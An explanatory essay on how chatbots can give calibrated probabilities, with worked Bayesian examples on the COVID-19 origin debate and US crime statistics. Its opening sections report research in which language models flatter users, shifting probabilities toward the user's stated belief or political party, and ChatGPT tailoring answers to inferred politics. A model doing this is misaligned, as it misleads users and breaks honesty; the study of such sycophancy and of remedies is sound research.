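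Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did use explicit probabilities, and they compared the shifts with Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should move a credence. Take a model that gives 40% to the claim that a wage rise cost jobs. It also says that a certain payroll pattern would have a 60% chance of appearing if the claim were true and a 30% chance if it were false. Once the pattern appears, the model's credence should be

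(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.42 ≈ 57%.

If the model instead answers 75% when the user adds "I believe it did", its answer is 18 points above what its own figures imply. This check needs no known outcome, so it would work on causal claims that never resolve. But because it measures consistency, a model with a badly wrong starting probability can pass.

Atwell and colleagues also asked each question with the same belief attributed to a named third person. Anyone's opinion might be weak evidence, but it shouldn't be treated as stronger evidence because it is the user's. Attributing the belief to the user rather than the third person shifted the log-odds by an extra 0.069 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.075 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.163 for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The smallest of these shifts would move a probability of 50% to about 52%, and the largest would move it to 76%.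 The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, so the figures may not carry over to politics.

### Testing a number's stability

A reader can test a chatbot's probability in an hour or so by choosing a precise claim, asking for a percentage several times in fresh chats, and then changing one thing at a time while keeping the request for a percentage the same. It helps to turn off memory and custom instructions first, because *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT tailored answers to political views it had inferred from them, even on unrelated topics.

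It helps to ask about a claim's negation too, since the two probabilities often don't add up to 100%. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) includes a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 50% to a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election and 55% to a non-Democrat winning. This case was chosen as an example of failure, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, measured the sums systematically in three small open models. The sums for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B averaged 118% in one experiment. On a controlled set of claims, the gap between the models' sums and 100% was two to ten times as large as the change caused by a paraphrase.

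Here are invented results for the claim that a state's rise to $15 reduced employment among workers under 25 by at least 1%:

| Prompt | Five answers (%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Plain claim | 30, 32, 35, 38, 40 | 35 |
| Negation of the claim | 71, 75, 76, 80, 83 | 77 |
| "the $15 wage mandate" | 31, 35, 36, 37, 41 | 36 |
| "the $15 living-wage law" | 28, 31, 33, 34, 39 | 33 |
| "I'm a Republican" | 41, 44, 46, 48, 51 | 46 |
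| "I'm a Democrat" | 28, 33, 34, 36, 39 | 34 |

Answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the difference between two averages of five answers has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 3-point gap between the loaded terms could easily be chance. The 12-point gap between the parties is nearly five standard errors, which is far too large to be chance. The probabilities for the claim and its negation, 35 and 77, add up to 112, and that 12-point excess over 100 is also far too large to be chance.

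*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares answers to choices described as gains or losses, and finds much more disagreement between framings than between repeats of one prompt. Without the repeats, a reader could mistake random variation for political bias.

The chatbot in the example shouldn't present 35% as a firm figure, because its answer to the negation implies 23% for the claim and it would give a Republican 46%. The test can't show which figure is closest to the truth, since a model that always answered 50% would pass. A single claim also can't reveal directional error, because the same model might raise its probabilities for left-friendly claims when a Democrat asks.

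### Remedies that researchers have measured

The simplest fix is to average the answer to a claim with the one implied by its negation. In the example, this gives (35 + 23)/2 = 29%. If the probabilities given for the claim and its negation add up to 1 + *d*, the average's Brier score is *d*²/4 lower than the mean score of the two wordings, or only 0.0036 lower when *d* = 0.12. The average can still score worse than the better wording. When Imel and Qi fed models' answers back to them over several rounds, the average beat the better wording for only one of the three models.

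Giving a model a political persona has little effect on how far users can shift its positions. Fu and colleagues gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The personas changed the models' starting positions but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users could shift them.

Atwell and colleagues tried correcting the probabilities a model had already given. They calibrated its initial probabilities against known outcomes and rescaled the later ones to match. The corrected probabilities followed Bayes' rule more closely, but the effect of the user's opinion barely changed. For Claude Haiku 4.5, that effect was 0.069 both before and after the correction.

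They also retrained Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. Training it on its own answers that best fitted Bayes' rule cut the extra shift for the user's opinion from 1.163 to 0.120. But the shift for a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.657, so the model now largely deferred to anyone's opinion rather than to the user's in particular. Training it to prefer the better-fitting of two answers left shifts of 0.408 for the user and 0.294 for the third person. When Atwell and colleagues took five samples per question, the total shift rose from 0.505 to 0.774 under the first method and fell to 0.344 under the second. Only the second method reduced sycophancy under both ways of asking, and they tested it on just one very small model.

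A developer could also keep the user's profile and opinions out of the prompt that produces the probability, and include only the claim and any evidence the user supplied. The user's party can't affect the number if the model never receives it, but loaded wording in the claim still could, and so could the model's assumptions about an unidentified user.

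## Building a probability from evidence: the origin of COVID-19

A chatbot that ignores the user's politics still has to turn evidence into a probability. Bayes' rule is the standard method, and several people have publicly applied it to the origin of COVID-19. The two hypotheses are that the virus passed naturally from an animal to a person, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, and that it escaped from a laboratory in the same city. Published odds range from 14,900 to 1 in favor of a laboratory escape to more than 1,000 to 1 against it, although the people who calculated them had largely the same facts.

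### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the probabilities of two hypotheses, so 80% against 20% is 4 to 1. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In this form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor.

Suppose fish die in a river below a chemical plant, and investigators want to know whether a leak killed them. Past records show one die-off caused by a leak for every 20 with other causes, so the prior odds are 1 to 20. The dead fish begin just below the plant's outlet pipe, which is 10 times as probable if the plant leaked. The water is short of oxygen (a factor of 5), and residents report a foul smell (a factor of 4). All of these figures are invented. The odds become

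1/20 × 10 × 5 × 4 = 10,

or 10 to 1 in favour of a leak, which is a probability of 10/11, or 91%.

This calculation assumes that the three items are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, learning one of them wouldn't change the probability of the others. But rotting fish smell and use up oxygen, whatever killed them. Once investigators know about the dead fish below the pipe, the low oxygen and the smell together may multiply the odds of a leak by only 1.2. All three items then multiply the odds by 12, which gives odds of 12/20 = 0.6 and a probability of 0.6/1.6 = 37.5%. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, investigators have to estimate each factor given the evidence they have already counted.

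### The Rootclaim debate

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which publishes Bayesian analyses of disputed questions. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which is that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer who had researched the subject on his own, took the bet, although the stake was a large part of his net worth. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the bet in *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024). He held the stakes for a fee of $1,000.

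The two sides agreed on two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. Will van Treuren is a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer is an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The debate had three sessions on video. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions from the judges and each other for three hours. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, replaced Wilf for the session on genetics.

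Miller relied mainly on evidence from the Huanan seafood market. The first five known cases were there, and about half of the first 40 were linked to it. Positive samples were concentrated near stalls that sold wildlife, including raccoon dogs, which can carry coronaviruses. Only about one in 10,000 Wuhan residents worked at the market, so Miller argued that a laboratory outbreak would have been very unlikely to appear there first. Wilf answered that the authorities had looked hardest for cases linked to the market and had sampled the wildlife area more heavily. He also pointed to later outbreaks in China that began in seafood markets without any infected wildlife, such as the one at Beijing's Xinfadi market. Miller replied that frozen fish had brought the virus to Xinfadi, and that doctors had found the earliest Wuhan cases before anyone began looking for market links.

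Wilf's side relied on the virus's genome and the location of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the leading coronavirus laboratory in Asia. Miller conceded that it was a coincidence for a natural outbreak to begin near the institute, but argued that Wuhan is a large city and a hub of the wildlife trade.

The dispute over the genome centred on the furin cleavage site, a short stretch of the spike protein that a human enzyme cuts, which helps the virus infect airway cells. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In a 2018 proposal called DEFUSE, the Wuhan institute and American colleagues had applied for money to add such sites to coronaviruses. The funder turned it down, but Deigin suggested that the institute did the work anyway. Miller objected that the site is an odd design that no engineer had used before, and that the institute was not known to have a virus close enough to SARS-CoV-2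 to start from. Deigin thought it might have had one that it hadn't yet published.

The two sides also disagreed about the early lineages of the virus, A and B, which differ by two mutations. Lineage A is closer to the bat viruses, but all the known market cases were lineage B. Deigin concluded that the virus had spread elsewhere in Wuhan before it reached the market. Miller argued that two infected animals had started separate outbreaks, with B crossing to humans a few days before A. He noted that the first lineage A cases were close to the market and that one sample from the market contained lineage A.

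Both judges decided for Miller. Alexander, who had been near 50% before the debate, moved to 90% for a natural origin.

### Where the estimates part

Alexander compiled his own numerical estimates and those of the debaters, the judges and Daniel Filan, another viewer. His comparison has 23 factors in addition to the prior odds. The table gives the product of the factors for each topic. Numbers above 1 favour a laboratory origin, and fractions below 1 favour a natural one.

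| | Wilf | Stansifer | Van Treuren | Alexander | Filan | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds, given an outbreak in Wuhan | 80 | 128 | 165 | 16 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Market evidence | 2 | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/167 | 1/2,500 | 1/133,000 |
| Two lineages | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 16 | 1/2,000 |
| Furin site and other genetic features | 50 | 40 | 4 | 25 | 24 | 1/200 |
| Whether the laboratory could and would have made the virus | 1/5 | 1/333 | 1/2,000 | 1/6 | 1/25 | 1 in a billion |
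| Other factors | 1/3 | 1/10 | 10 | 1/2 | 1.3 | 1/40 |
| Final odds | 533 to 1 for the laboratory | 1,302 to 1 against | 285 to 1 against | 17 to 1 against | 25 to 1 against | about 5 × 10²⁰ to 1 against |

The prior odds compare the yearly chance of a pandemic from a leak at the institute, assuming it had such a virus, with the yearly chance of a natural one starting in Wuhan. Wilf put the chance of a leak at 15% a year and the chance that a leak would start a pandemic at 40%, for a combined 6% a year. He expected a natural coronavirus pandemic every 20 years and gave it a 1.5% chance of starting in Wuhan, for a combined 0.075% a year. Dividing 6% by 0.075% gives prior odds of 80 to 1 in favour of the laboratory. Even Miller's prior odds favour the laboratory. The laboratory's location caused little disagreement, because everyone put the chance that a natural pandemic would start in Wuhan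 between 1% and 3%.

The genetic features, which take up much of the public argument, don't explain the gap either. Wilf, Stansifer, Alexander and Filan all gave them a combined factor between 24 and 50 in favour of the laboratory. The judges gave the lineages no weight in their calculations, while Filan and Miller disagreed about which origin the lineages favour.

Most of the gap between Wilf and the others comes from the market evidence. Changing only the market factor to Wilf's value of 2 raises the probability of a laboratory origin from 0.1% to 75% for Stansifer, from 0.3% to 88% for van Treuren and from 6% to 95% for Alexander. With Stansifer's market factor, Wilf's odds change from 533 to 1 in favor of a laboratory origin to about 7.5 to 1 against. In a reply quoted in Alexander's follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Wilf says that the case for a natural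 origin rests on this single piece of evidence.

The judges didn't base their verdicts on these products. According to Alexander, Stansifer wrote 30,000 words of reasoning and added a calculation only because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's. Van Treuren reasoned both intuitively and numerically and got the same answer. He thought Bayesian methods "maximize legibility, not objectivity", because people use intuition to choose the evidence and the values.

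### What each side thinks went wrong

Wilf's (2024) main complaint, in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, is that he was cautious and Miller wasn't. Rootclaim avoids extreme factors by looking for the best explanation of each piece of evidence under the hypothesis that the evidence counts against. Wilf could have claimed odds of a million to one against the furin site evolving naturally, for example, but used a factor of 20. He argues that evidence on his side therefore moved the total much less than evidence on Miller's. When the judges couldn't decide between two figures, he says, they settled on something like an average, which favoured whoever had been more extreme.

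His principle is sound. A DNA test may have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching a random innocent person, but the chance that an innocent suspect will match is much higher, because laboratories mix up samples. The same reasoning limits the market factor. Suppose that an outbreak from a laboratory would surface at Huanan with a probability of 1 in 10,000 if Miller's reasoning is right, and 1 in 10 if seafood markets are where first clusters tend to appear. Someone who gives the second view only a 5% chance should put the probability at

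0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005,

or about 1 in 200. (The 5% and the 1 in 10 are invented.) A small doubt about the argument has weakened the evidence fiftyfold.

People can also be too cautious about assigning low probabilities. Alexander imagines 100 absurd reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone who refused to put any of them below 1% would conclude that the sun has only about a 37% chance of rising.

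Wilf also says that his critics confused a probability with a Bayes factor. The 1 in 10,000 is the chance of the market cluster if the virus came from a laboratory. The Bayes factor is that chance divided by the chance of the cluster if the virus came from an animal, which Wilf puts below 3% because a natural outbreak could have begun at a restaurant or elsewhere. With 3%, the factor falls from 10,000 to 300. Alexander accepted part of this and estimated that the market accounted for a quarter of the opportunities for a natural outbreak in Wuhan, which reduced his factor from 10,000 to 2,500. He then divided by five to allow for Wilf's firm disagreement, which left 500.

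Miller's column also needs a correction. During the debate, Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to one for the laboratory, to show where the evidence would lead without allowing for human error. Miller answered with a slide that multiplied some twenty steps into odds of about 10²⁵ to one for a natural origin. Alexander's first account made Miller look reckless because it replaced Wilf's extreme figures with Rootclaim's adjusted ones, at Wilf's request, but kept Miller's. Miller cared less about the calculation and had not asked for a change. In *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander apologised and said that Miller's figures were "100% trolling". Both before and after the debate, Miller actually thought a natural origin was at least 90% likely.

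Without Miller's column, the estimates still differ by a factor of almost 700,000. The estimates from the four people who weren't debating differ by a factor of nearly 80.

### Faults that affect both sides

The most common error is treating dependent evidence as independent. On one slide, Miller gave two oddities of the furin site chances of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, then multiplied them to get 1 in 200. But a scientist who chooses one unusual feature is more likely to choose another, perhaps because the experiment is about unusual sites. Supporters of the laboratory hypothesis make the same error. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19*, a reply to a series of posts supporting that hypothesis, objects to multiplying a coincidence of place by a coincidence of time. Both look suspicious because of the DEFUSE proposal, so they are partly dependent.

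Some factors depend on the choice of reference class, the group of cases that supplies the base rate. The criticised posts compare Wuhan with the whole of China and get 0.5%. Wuhan has 11 million of the 400 million city dwellers in the parts of China and South-East Asia where such a virus could plausibly emerge, which gives 2.75%, and its role as a transport hub might justify 5%. Using 5% instead of 0.5% makes the laboratory side's strongest coincidence a tenth as strong. The market figure depends just as much on the reference class. About one resident in 10,000 worked at Huanan, but it was the largest seafood market in central China, and the chance that an outbreak would first appear at such a market may be far higher.

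People also notice coincidences after the event and then calculate how unlikely they were. A virus with fifty features will probably have one that only one virus in fifty shares. A virus that causes a pandemic is also bound to be unusual, so the rare furin site in SARS-CoV-2 is less surprising than a comparison with hundreds of harmless relatives suggests. Alexander thinks the problem of hindsight mostly doesn't apply to the furin site, because people suspected a laboratory before anyone noticed the site. A coincidence on the market side is that a virologist had photographed raccoon dogs at the Huanan market in 2014 as an example of where a pandemic might start. Wilf replies that people found this picture only by searching afterwards. However, scientists had been warning about such markets in print since at least 2004.

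Large Bayes factors on both sides of a question are a warning sign. If the market cluster were 10,000 times more probable under a natural origin, and the furin site 10,000 times more probable under a laboratory origin, then a one-in-10,000 coincidence happened whichever hypothesis is true. It is more likely that one of the estimates is wrong.

"Laboratory" and "natural" each cover several hypotheses. A laboratory could have released an engineered virus or one it had collected from bats and never altered. Doubts about whether the institute could have built the virus reduce only the probability of the engineered version, so an estimate that leaves out the unaltered one can make the total probability of a laboratory origin far too low. Likewise, evidence against an origin at the Huanan market isn't automatically evidence for a laboratory, since an animal could have infected someone elsewhere.

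### Other estimates

Andrew Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, published the most confident calculation for the laboratory. His overall Bayes factor of 14,900 is the product of four parts:

- The outbreak began in China: 2.3.
- Given that it began in China, it began in Wuhan: 20.
- The pattern of early cases with no known link to the market: 27.
- The pattern of cases among the market's vendors: 12.

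With even prior odds, this would make a laboratory origin more than 99.99% likely. Levin's two factors for the pattern of cases multiply to 324 to 1 in favour of a laboratory origin, whereas Stansifer put the market evidence at 2,000 to 1 against it. Levin gave his reasons at a seminar recorded in the Hoover Institution's *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19* (2024). He said that only eight to ten of the market's 676 vendors sold live mammals, and that they sold about one raccoon dog a day. By contrast, during the SARS outbreak of the early 2000s, restaurants in southern China kept stacks of caged civets, which infected people.

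In the post *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman, an authority on Bayesian methods, wrote that he didn't know whether Levin's paper was sound. He hadn't worked through the biology, and he thought any such calculation was difficult because it is hard to decide what counts as data and the hypotheses are too loosely specified to give the data a definite probability. In a comment on the post, the physicist Michael Weissman added that Levin had compared the laboratory hypothesis only with the market version of a natural origin.

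Researchers still dispute whether the outbreak began at the market. In a draft revised in August, Weissman (2026) challenges an influential 2022 paper that traced it there. He considers a laboratory origin much more probable, but says this analysis has no direct bearing on natural origins that don't involve the market. Rasmussen, in *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, argues that the evidence, though incomplete, fits an animal source at the market and is incompatible with every laboratory hypothesis proposed so far.

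Groups tend to give more moderate figures. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute surveyed 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other scientists from 47 countries for a 2024 report. On average, they gave a natural origin 77% and a research accident 21%. Critics of the survey point out that a substantial share of respondents claimed to know a nonexistent study. Alexander reports that some virologists privately put the odds near 50–50 early in the pandemic while trying to keep the public from taking a leak seriously, although expert opinion has since moved towards a natural origin as new research appeared. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a natural origin 75%. They listed the Rootclaim debate among ten especially interesting sources, so their figure isn't fully independent of it.

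Government agencies disagree about the origin. In a US intelligence summary declassified in June 2023, the National Intelligence Council and four agencies leaned towards a natural origin, while the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory. The CIA also came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, though with low confidence. In March 2025 the newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95% in 2020. The World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source. The group could not rule out a laboratory because China had not provided the information it requested.

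Treating each body's conclusion as a separate vote would repeat the mistake of multiplying dependent evidence as if it were independent, since most of them studied the same early cases and viral genome. The intelligence agencies may have information that outsiders don't, but a chatbot can't examine it.

### What a chatbot could say

A chatbot could defensibly put the probability of a natural rather than a laboratory origin at about 75%, say that anything from 55% to 90% is reasonable, and add that confidence in the evidence is low. The middle of that range is close to the figures from the scientists and the superforecasters. The lower end allows for the agencies that lean towards a laboratory origin and for evidence that China may have withheld. The range is a judgement, not the result of a formula. Wilf and Weissman would reject it because they think the market cluster is weak evidence,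 and the answer should explain this to the user.

The same standard rules out a probability of 99% for either side. A chatbot that dismissed Levin's 14,900 to 1 as overconfident but repeated Stansifer's 1,302 to 1 as a finding would be making a directional error, as would one that did the opposite. Both odds depend on factors for which informed people's estimates differ by hundreds or thousands of times.

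A developer could have a model estimate each factor several times, in separate chats, and publish the spread of estimates with the answer. Alexander proposed a similar test for Rootclaim, in which five trained people would independently analyse the same question. Wilf doubted that it would persuade a wide audience but had no better idea. Wide disagreement between the estimates would show that a single figure was too precise, though agreement wouldn't prove the model right.

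A chatbot that lists the factors can also state what would change its answer. An infected animal from the farms that supplied the market would strengthen the natural hypothesis. Records proving that the Wuhan institute had made such a virus would remove the discount in the table's fifth row. Van Treuren's estimate for the laboratory would then rise to 88%, but Stansifer's would rise only to about 20%. Stansifer gives more weight to the market and still thinks a cover-up would probably have failed.

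## Stating confidence about crime trends when the statistics have gaps

When a user asks whether crime is rising, a chatbot can look up official counts, but these have gaps that change from year to year. Some gaps are so small that a chatbot can be almost certain a type of crime fell, even if it can't say by exactly how much, while others are big enough to make a rise look like a fall.

### How the United States counts crime

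American police agencies voluntarily send the FBI records of the crimes they know about, and the FBI estimates the data that agencies don't send. Agencies serving 96.2% of the population sent data for the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The FBI counts murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault (a serious attack, often with a weapon) as violent crime. Its figures omit crimes that nobody reports and are inaccurate when officers misclassify crimes.

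The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) asks people about crimes they suffered in the previous six months, whether or not they told the police. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) reports that the survey covers about 240,000 people in a typical year. Police learned of 48% of the violent crimes and 30% of the property crimes in the 2024 survey. The survey can't count murders, and it leaves out children under 12, homeless people, people in institutions and crimes against businesses. It also lags, because the 2024 edition covers crimes from July 2023 to November 2024.

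Death certificates provide a count of homicides that doesn't depend on police agencies sending data to the FBI. Medical examiners and coroners certify the cause of death, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiles the results. This count includes some killings that the FBI excludes, such as those in self-defence. The certificates give little detail about the circumstances, and the count takes longer to become final.

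Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation’s Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, set the survey beside estimates from police data. These are violent crimes per 1,000 people, without simple assault (an attack that involves no weapon or serious injury):

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, all crimes | 7.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Survey, crimes reported to police | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
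| Police-based estimate | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

From 2019 to 2020, the survey rate fell by 23% while the police-based rate rose slightly. In 2022, the survey rate rose by 75%, but the FBI's first figures for that year showed violent crime falling by about 2%, so for a while each political side had an official number to quote.

Police counts and the victim survey can split because victims' willingness to call the police changes. The share of these crimes reported to police rose from 50.6% in 2023 to 60.2% in 2024, which would have raised police counts by 19% if crime had stayed the same. Sampling error in the survey can also cause a split, and it was larger than usual in 2024 because half the sample was testing a new questionnaire. The two sources also cover different people and different months. Changes in reporting don't explain the 2020 split, because the survey's count of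 crimes reported to police fell too.

### The year with a third of the country missing

Under the FBI's old system, agencies sent totals that counted only the most serious offence in each incident. The newer National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS) records details of each incident and up to ten offences. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the old format, and many agencies weren't ready. About 7,000 of some 18,000 agencies, covering 35% of the population, were missing from that year's data, according to The Marshall Project's *The Problem With the FBI’s Missing Crime Data* (2022). The same outlet's *What Did FBI Data Say About Crime in 2021* (2022) lists New York City and Los Angeles among those missing.

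The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated crime figures for police agencies that had submitted no data or only part of a year's, and included margins of error. These estimates assume that agencies with missing data had crime patterns like those of similar agencies that reported. In the first results, murder rose about 4% and violent crime fell about 1%, but officials cautioned that neither change was statistically significant.

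The FBI later resumed accepting the old format alongside the new one, and its revisions changed the direction of both disputed trends. In the FBI's current table, the murder rate falls from 6.6 per 100,000 people in 2020 to 6.5 in 2021. Adding up the table's rates for the four violent offences gives a rise of about 5% in 2022, whereas the first release showed a fall. According to a footnote, the 2021 figures aren't nationally representative and can't be compared with other years. A chatbot can avoid the problem by comparing 2020 with 2022. The violent crime rate was 389.2 in 2020 and 389.5 in 2022, which is no meaningful change.

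### Worst-case bounds

Someone who doesn't know what happened in the missing places can still work out how much it could matter. Suppose agencies that had 80% of last year's crime report a 10% fall, and crime in the remaining places changed by somewhere between −20% and +10%. (The figures are invented.) The national change is then between

0.8 × (−10%) + 0.2 × (−20%) = −12%

and

0.8 × (−10%) + 0.2 × (+10%) = −6%.

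Crime fell in every case, so the sign is certain although the size isn't. Crime in the missing places would have to rise by more than 40% to cancel the fall, because 0.2 × 40% equals the 8 points that the reporting agencies contribute. Stronger assumptions about the missing places give a narrower range:

| Assumed change in the missing places | National change |
|---|---|
| Anything possible (crime can't fall by more than 100%) | −28% or higher, with no upper limit |
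| Between −20% and +10% | −12% to −6% |
| Between −20% and 0% | −12% to −8% |
| Within 5 points of the reporting agencies | −11% to −9% |
| Same as the reporting agencies | −10% |

A published figure of "−10%" normally rests on an assumption like the one in the last row, and a reader can't tell from the number how much the assumption contributed. The economist Charles Manski, who developed bounds of this kind, has criticised policy analysts for hiding such assumptions behind exact figures. An assumption needs its own evidence, and the assumption that missing agencies matched the reporting ones was hard to defend in 2021, when the two largest cities were missing.

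With gaps as large as that year's, the data may not show whether crime rose or fell. If agencies that account for 65% of crime report a 1% fall, and the change among the rest could be anywhere from −10% to +10%, the national change is between about −4% and +3%.

The gap in 2025 was far smaller, because the places that reported had 96.2% of the population. If they also had 96.2% of murders, and murders there fell by the FBI's figure of 18.1%, murders everywhere else would have had to rise by about 460% to cancel the fall.

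For violent crime as a whole, the agencies missing from the data matter less than the crimes victims don't report. If victims reported 60.2% of serious violent crimes in 2024 and 54.6% in 2025, police counts would fall by 9.3%, the same drop the FBI published, even if crime hadn't changed. A shift of that size is plausible enough that we can't tell from police counts alone whether violent crime rose or fell.

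### When the police change what they record

In August 2025 President Trump declared a crime emergency in Washington, DC, and took temporary control of its police, saying that violent crime was getting worse, but police figures showed it falling. For all of 2025, they showed a 28% drop in violent crime (Washington Examiner, *Oversight says DC police chief ‘undermined’ accuracy of crime data*, 2025) and a 32% drop in homicides, to 127 (Associated Press, *DC’s inspector general is investigating police crime statistics*, 2026).

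Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee alleged in *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) that the police chief, Pamela Smith, had undermined the accuracy of these figures. Federal prosecutors found that officers had misclassified a significant number of reports in ways that made crime look lower. Smith denied the allegations, and neither investigation led to charges. The committee's Democratic staff responded in *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration’s Attacks* (2025) that crime in the city had fallen significantly since 2023. In July 2026 the city's inspector general reported a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" of controls between 2015 and 2025 but made no finding of intent, according to the Associated Press' *Washington crime stats system experienced a ‘systemic breakdown’ of internal controls* (2026).

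Misclassification distorts a trend only if its rate changes. If Washington officers hid 10% of violent crimes in both 2024 and 2025, the recorded fall of 28% would still be right. If they hid 10% in 2024, they would have had to hide about 35% in 2025 for the true number to stay the same. No published audit gives those shares, so a chatbot should put the probability that violent crime fell in Washington in 2025 at perhaps 90% and treat the 28% figure as doubtful. The homicide trend is much more certain, because faking it would have meant concealing about 60 deaths.

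Better recording can make crime appear to rise. By April 2026, overall crime in Washington was down 25% from the year before, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 35%, according to FOX 5 DC's *House Oversight Committee demands DC police records on alleged crime data manipulation* (2026). FOX 5 DC's *Decade-long breakdown in DC crime reporting revealed in inspector general report* notes that the police department had trained all its members in crime classification in March. Stricter classification might explain part of the rise in assaults, though nobody has shown that it does.

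In 2014 the police inspectorate for England and Wales estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of all crimes reported to them and a third of violent offences. Forces then improved their recording, and the Home Office widened the category of violence. Police-recorded violence roughly tripled between 2013 and 2020, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales, which interviews households much as the NCVS does, showed violence falling by about a third. The Office for National Statistics treats the survey as the better guide to trends in common kinds of violence. A chatbot that relied on police records would have confidently and wrongly told British users that violence was rising sharply.

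### The latest national figures

The FBI columns below show changes in the number of offences, and the 2026 figures are preliminary. The survey column shows preliminary changes in rates, taken from CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026) and The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows* (2026).

| Offence | FBI, 2025 | Survey, 2025 | FBI, first half of 2026 |
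|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −18.1% | not covered | −23.0% |
| Rape (survey: all sexual assault) | −7.6% | −11% | −18.6% |
| Robbery | −18.5% | −27% | −19.6% |
| Aggravated assault | −7.2% | −31% | −7.2% |
| Violent crime, without simple assault | −9.3% | −25% | −10.6% |
| Property crime | −12.4% | −19% | not given |

The 2025 murder rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people equals those of 1955 and 1956, the lowest since the FBI's estimates began in 1936.

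The Real-Time Crime Index, now called the Crime Index, publishes faster figures from a sample of police agencies. Its founder, the crime analyst Jeff Asher, put the 2025 fall in murder at nearly 20% (Axios, *U.S. murders on pace for largest one-year drop on record*, 2025), within 2 percentage points of the FBI's later estimate. The index showed murder down 30% in January 2026 (Asher, *Murder & Gun Violence Are Still Falling Fast*, 2026), but by April the fall for the year so far was 18.7%, with all violent crime down 6.4% (Michigan Public, *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low*, 2026). Asher considers the April data a strong sign that murder will fall this year but a poor guide to how far (*Murder in the US Fell Dramatically in the First Half of 2026*, 2026).

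All these murder figures come from police departments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The survey doesn't depend on police records, so its agreement on other violent crimes is stronger evidence. However, only 53% of eligible households completed interviews, and the questionnaire is new. The old questionnaire gave 97.6 property crimes per 1,000 households in 2024, while the new one gave 138.0 in 2024 and 111.2 in 2025. Comparing the old 2024 figure with the new 2025 figure would suggest a 14% rise, but the new questionnaire shows a 19% fall between those years.

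### Start year, place and offence

Accurate figures can also support opposite answers. These changes in the FBI's estimated rates all end in 2025:

| Offence | Since 2014 | Since 2019 | Since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | −7% | −18% | −38% |
| Robbery | −51% | −37% | −26% |
| Aggravated assault | +4% | −1% | −13% |

Politicians can make either party's record on murder look good or bad by choosing how to count 2020, the first pandemic year. For Trump's first term, the murder rate fell by 7% from 2016 to 2019 but rose by 22% from 2016 to 2020. For Joe Biden's term, it fell by 23% if the comparison starts in 2020 but rose by 2% if it starts in 2019. A chatbot that picks flattering years for one president and unflattering years for the other makes a directional error even if all its numbers are correct.

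The choice of place matters just as much. Homicides in large cities fell by 18% in the first half of 2026, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Homicide Likely Reaching a New Historic Low* (2026), but they rose in about a third of the 30 cities in its homicide sample, including by 55% in San Francisco (Fortune, 2026). San Francisco was not among the four cities with more homicides than in the first half of 2019, which were Norfolk, Austin, Pittsburgh and Minneapolis, according to FOX 26 Houston's *US homicides on pace for a historic low in 2026, report finds* (2026).

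Trump has variously claimed that crime in Washington fell by 81%, 88% or 92%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that when reporters asked for clarification, White House officials pointed to arson, an offence that went from four cases to one.

### What a chatbot could answer

Users who ask "Is crime falling?" rarely name an offence or a year, so the chatbot has to choose both and state its choice. For the United States in 2025, compared with 2024, it could defensibly give the following answer, in which the probabilities are judgements.

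| Claim | Probability | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Murders fell | over 99% | very high |
| Murders fell by more than 15% | 95% | high |
| Violent crime fell, including unreported crime but not simple assault | 95% | high |
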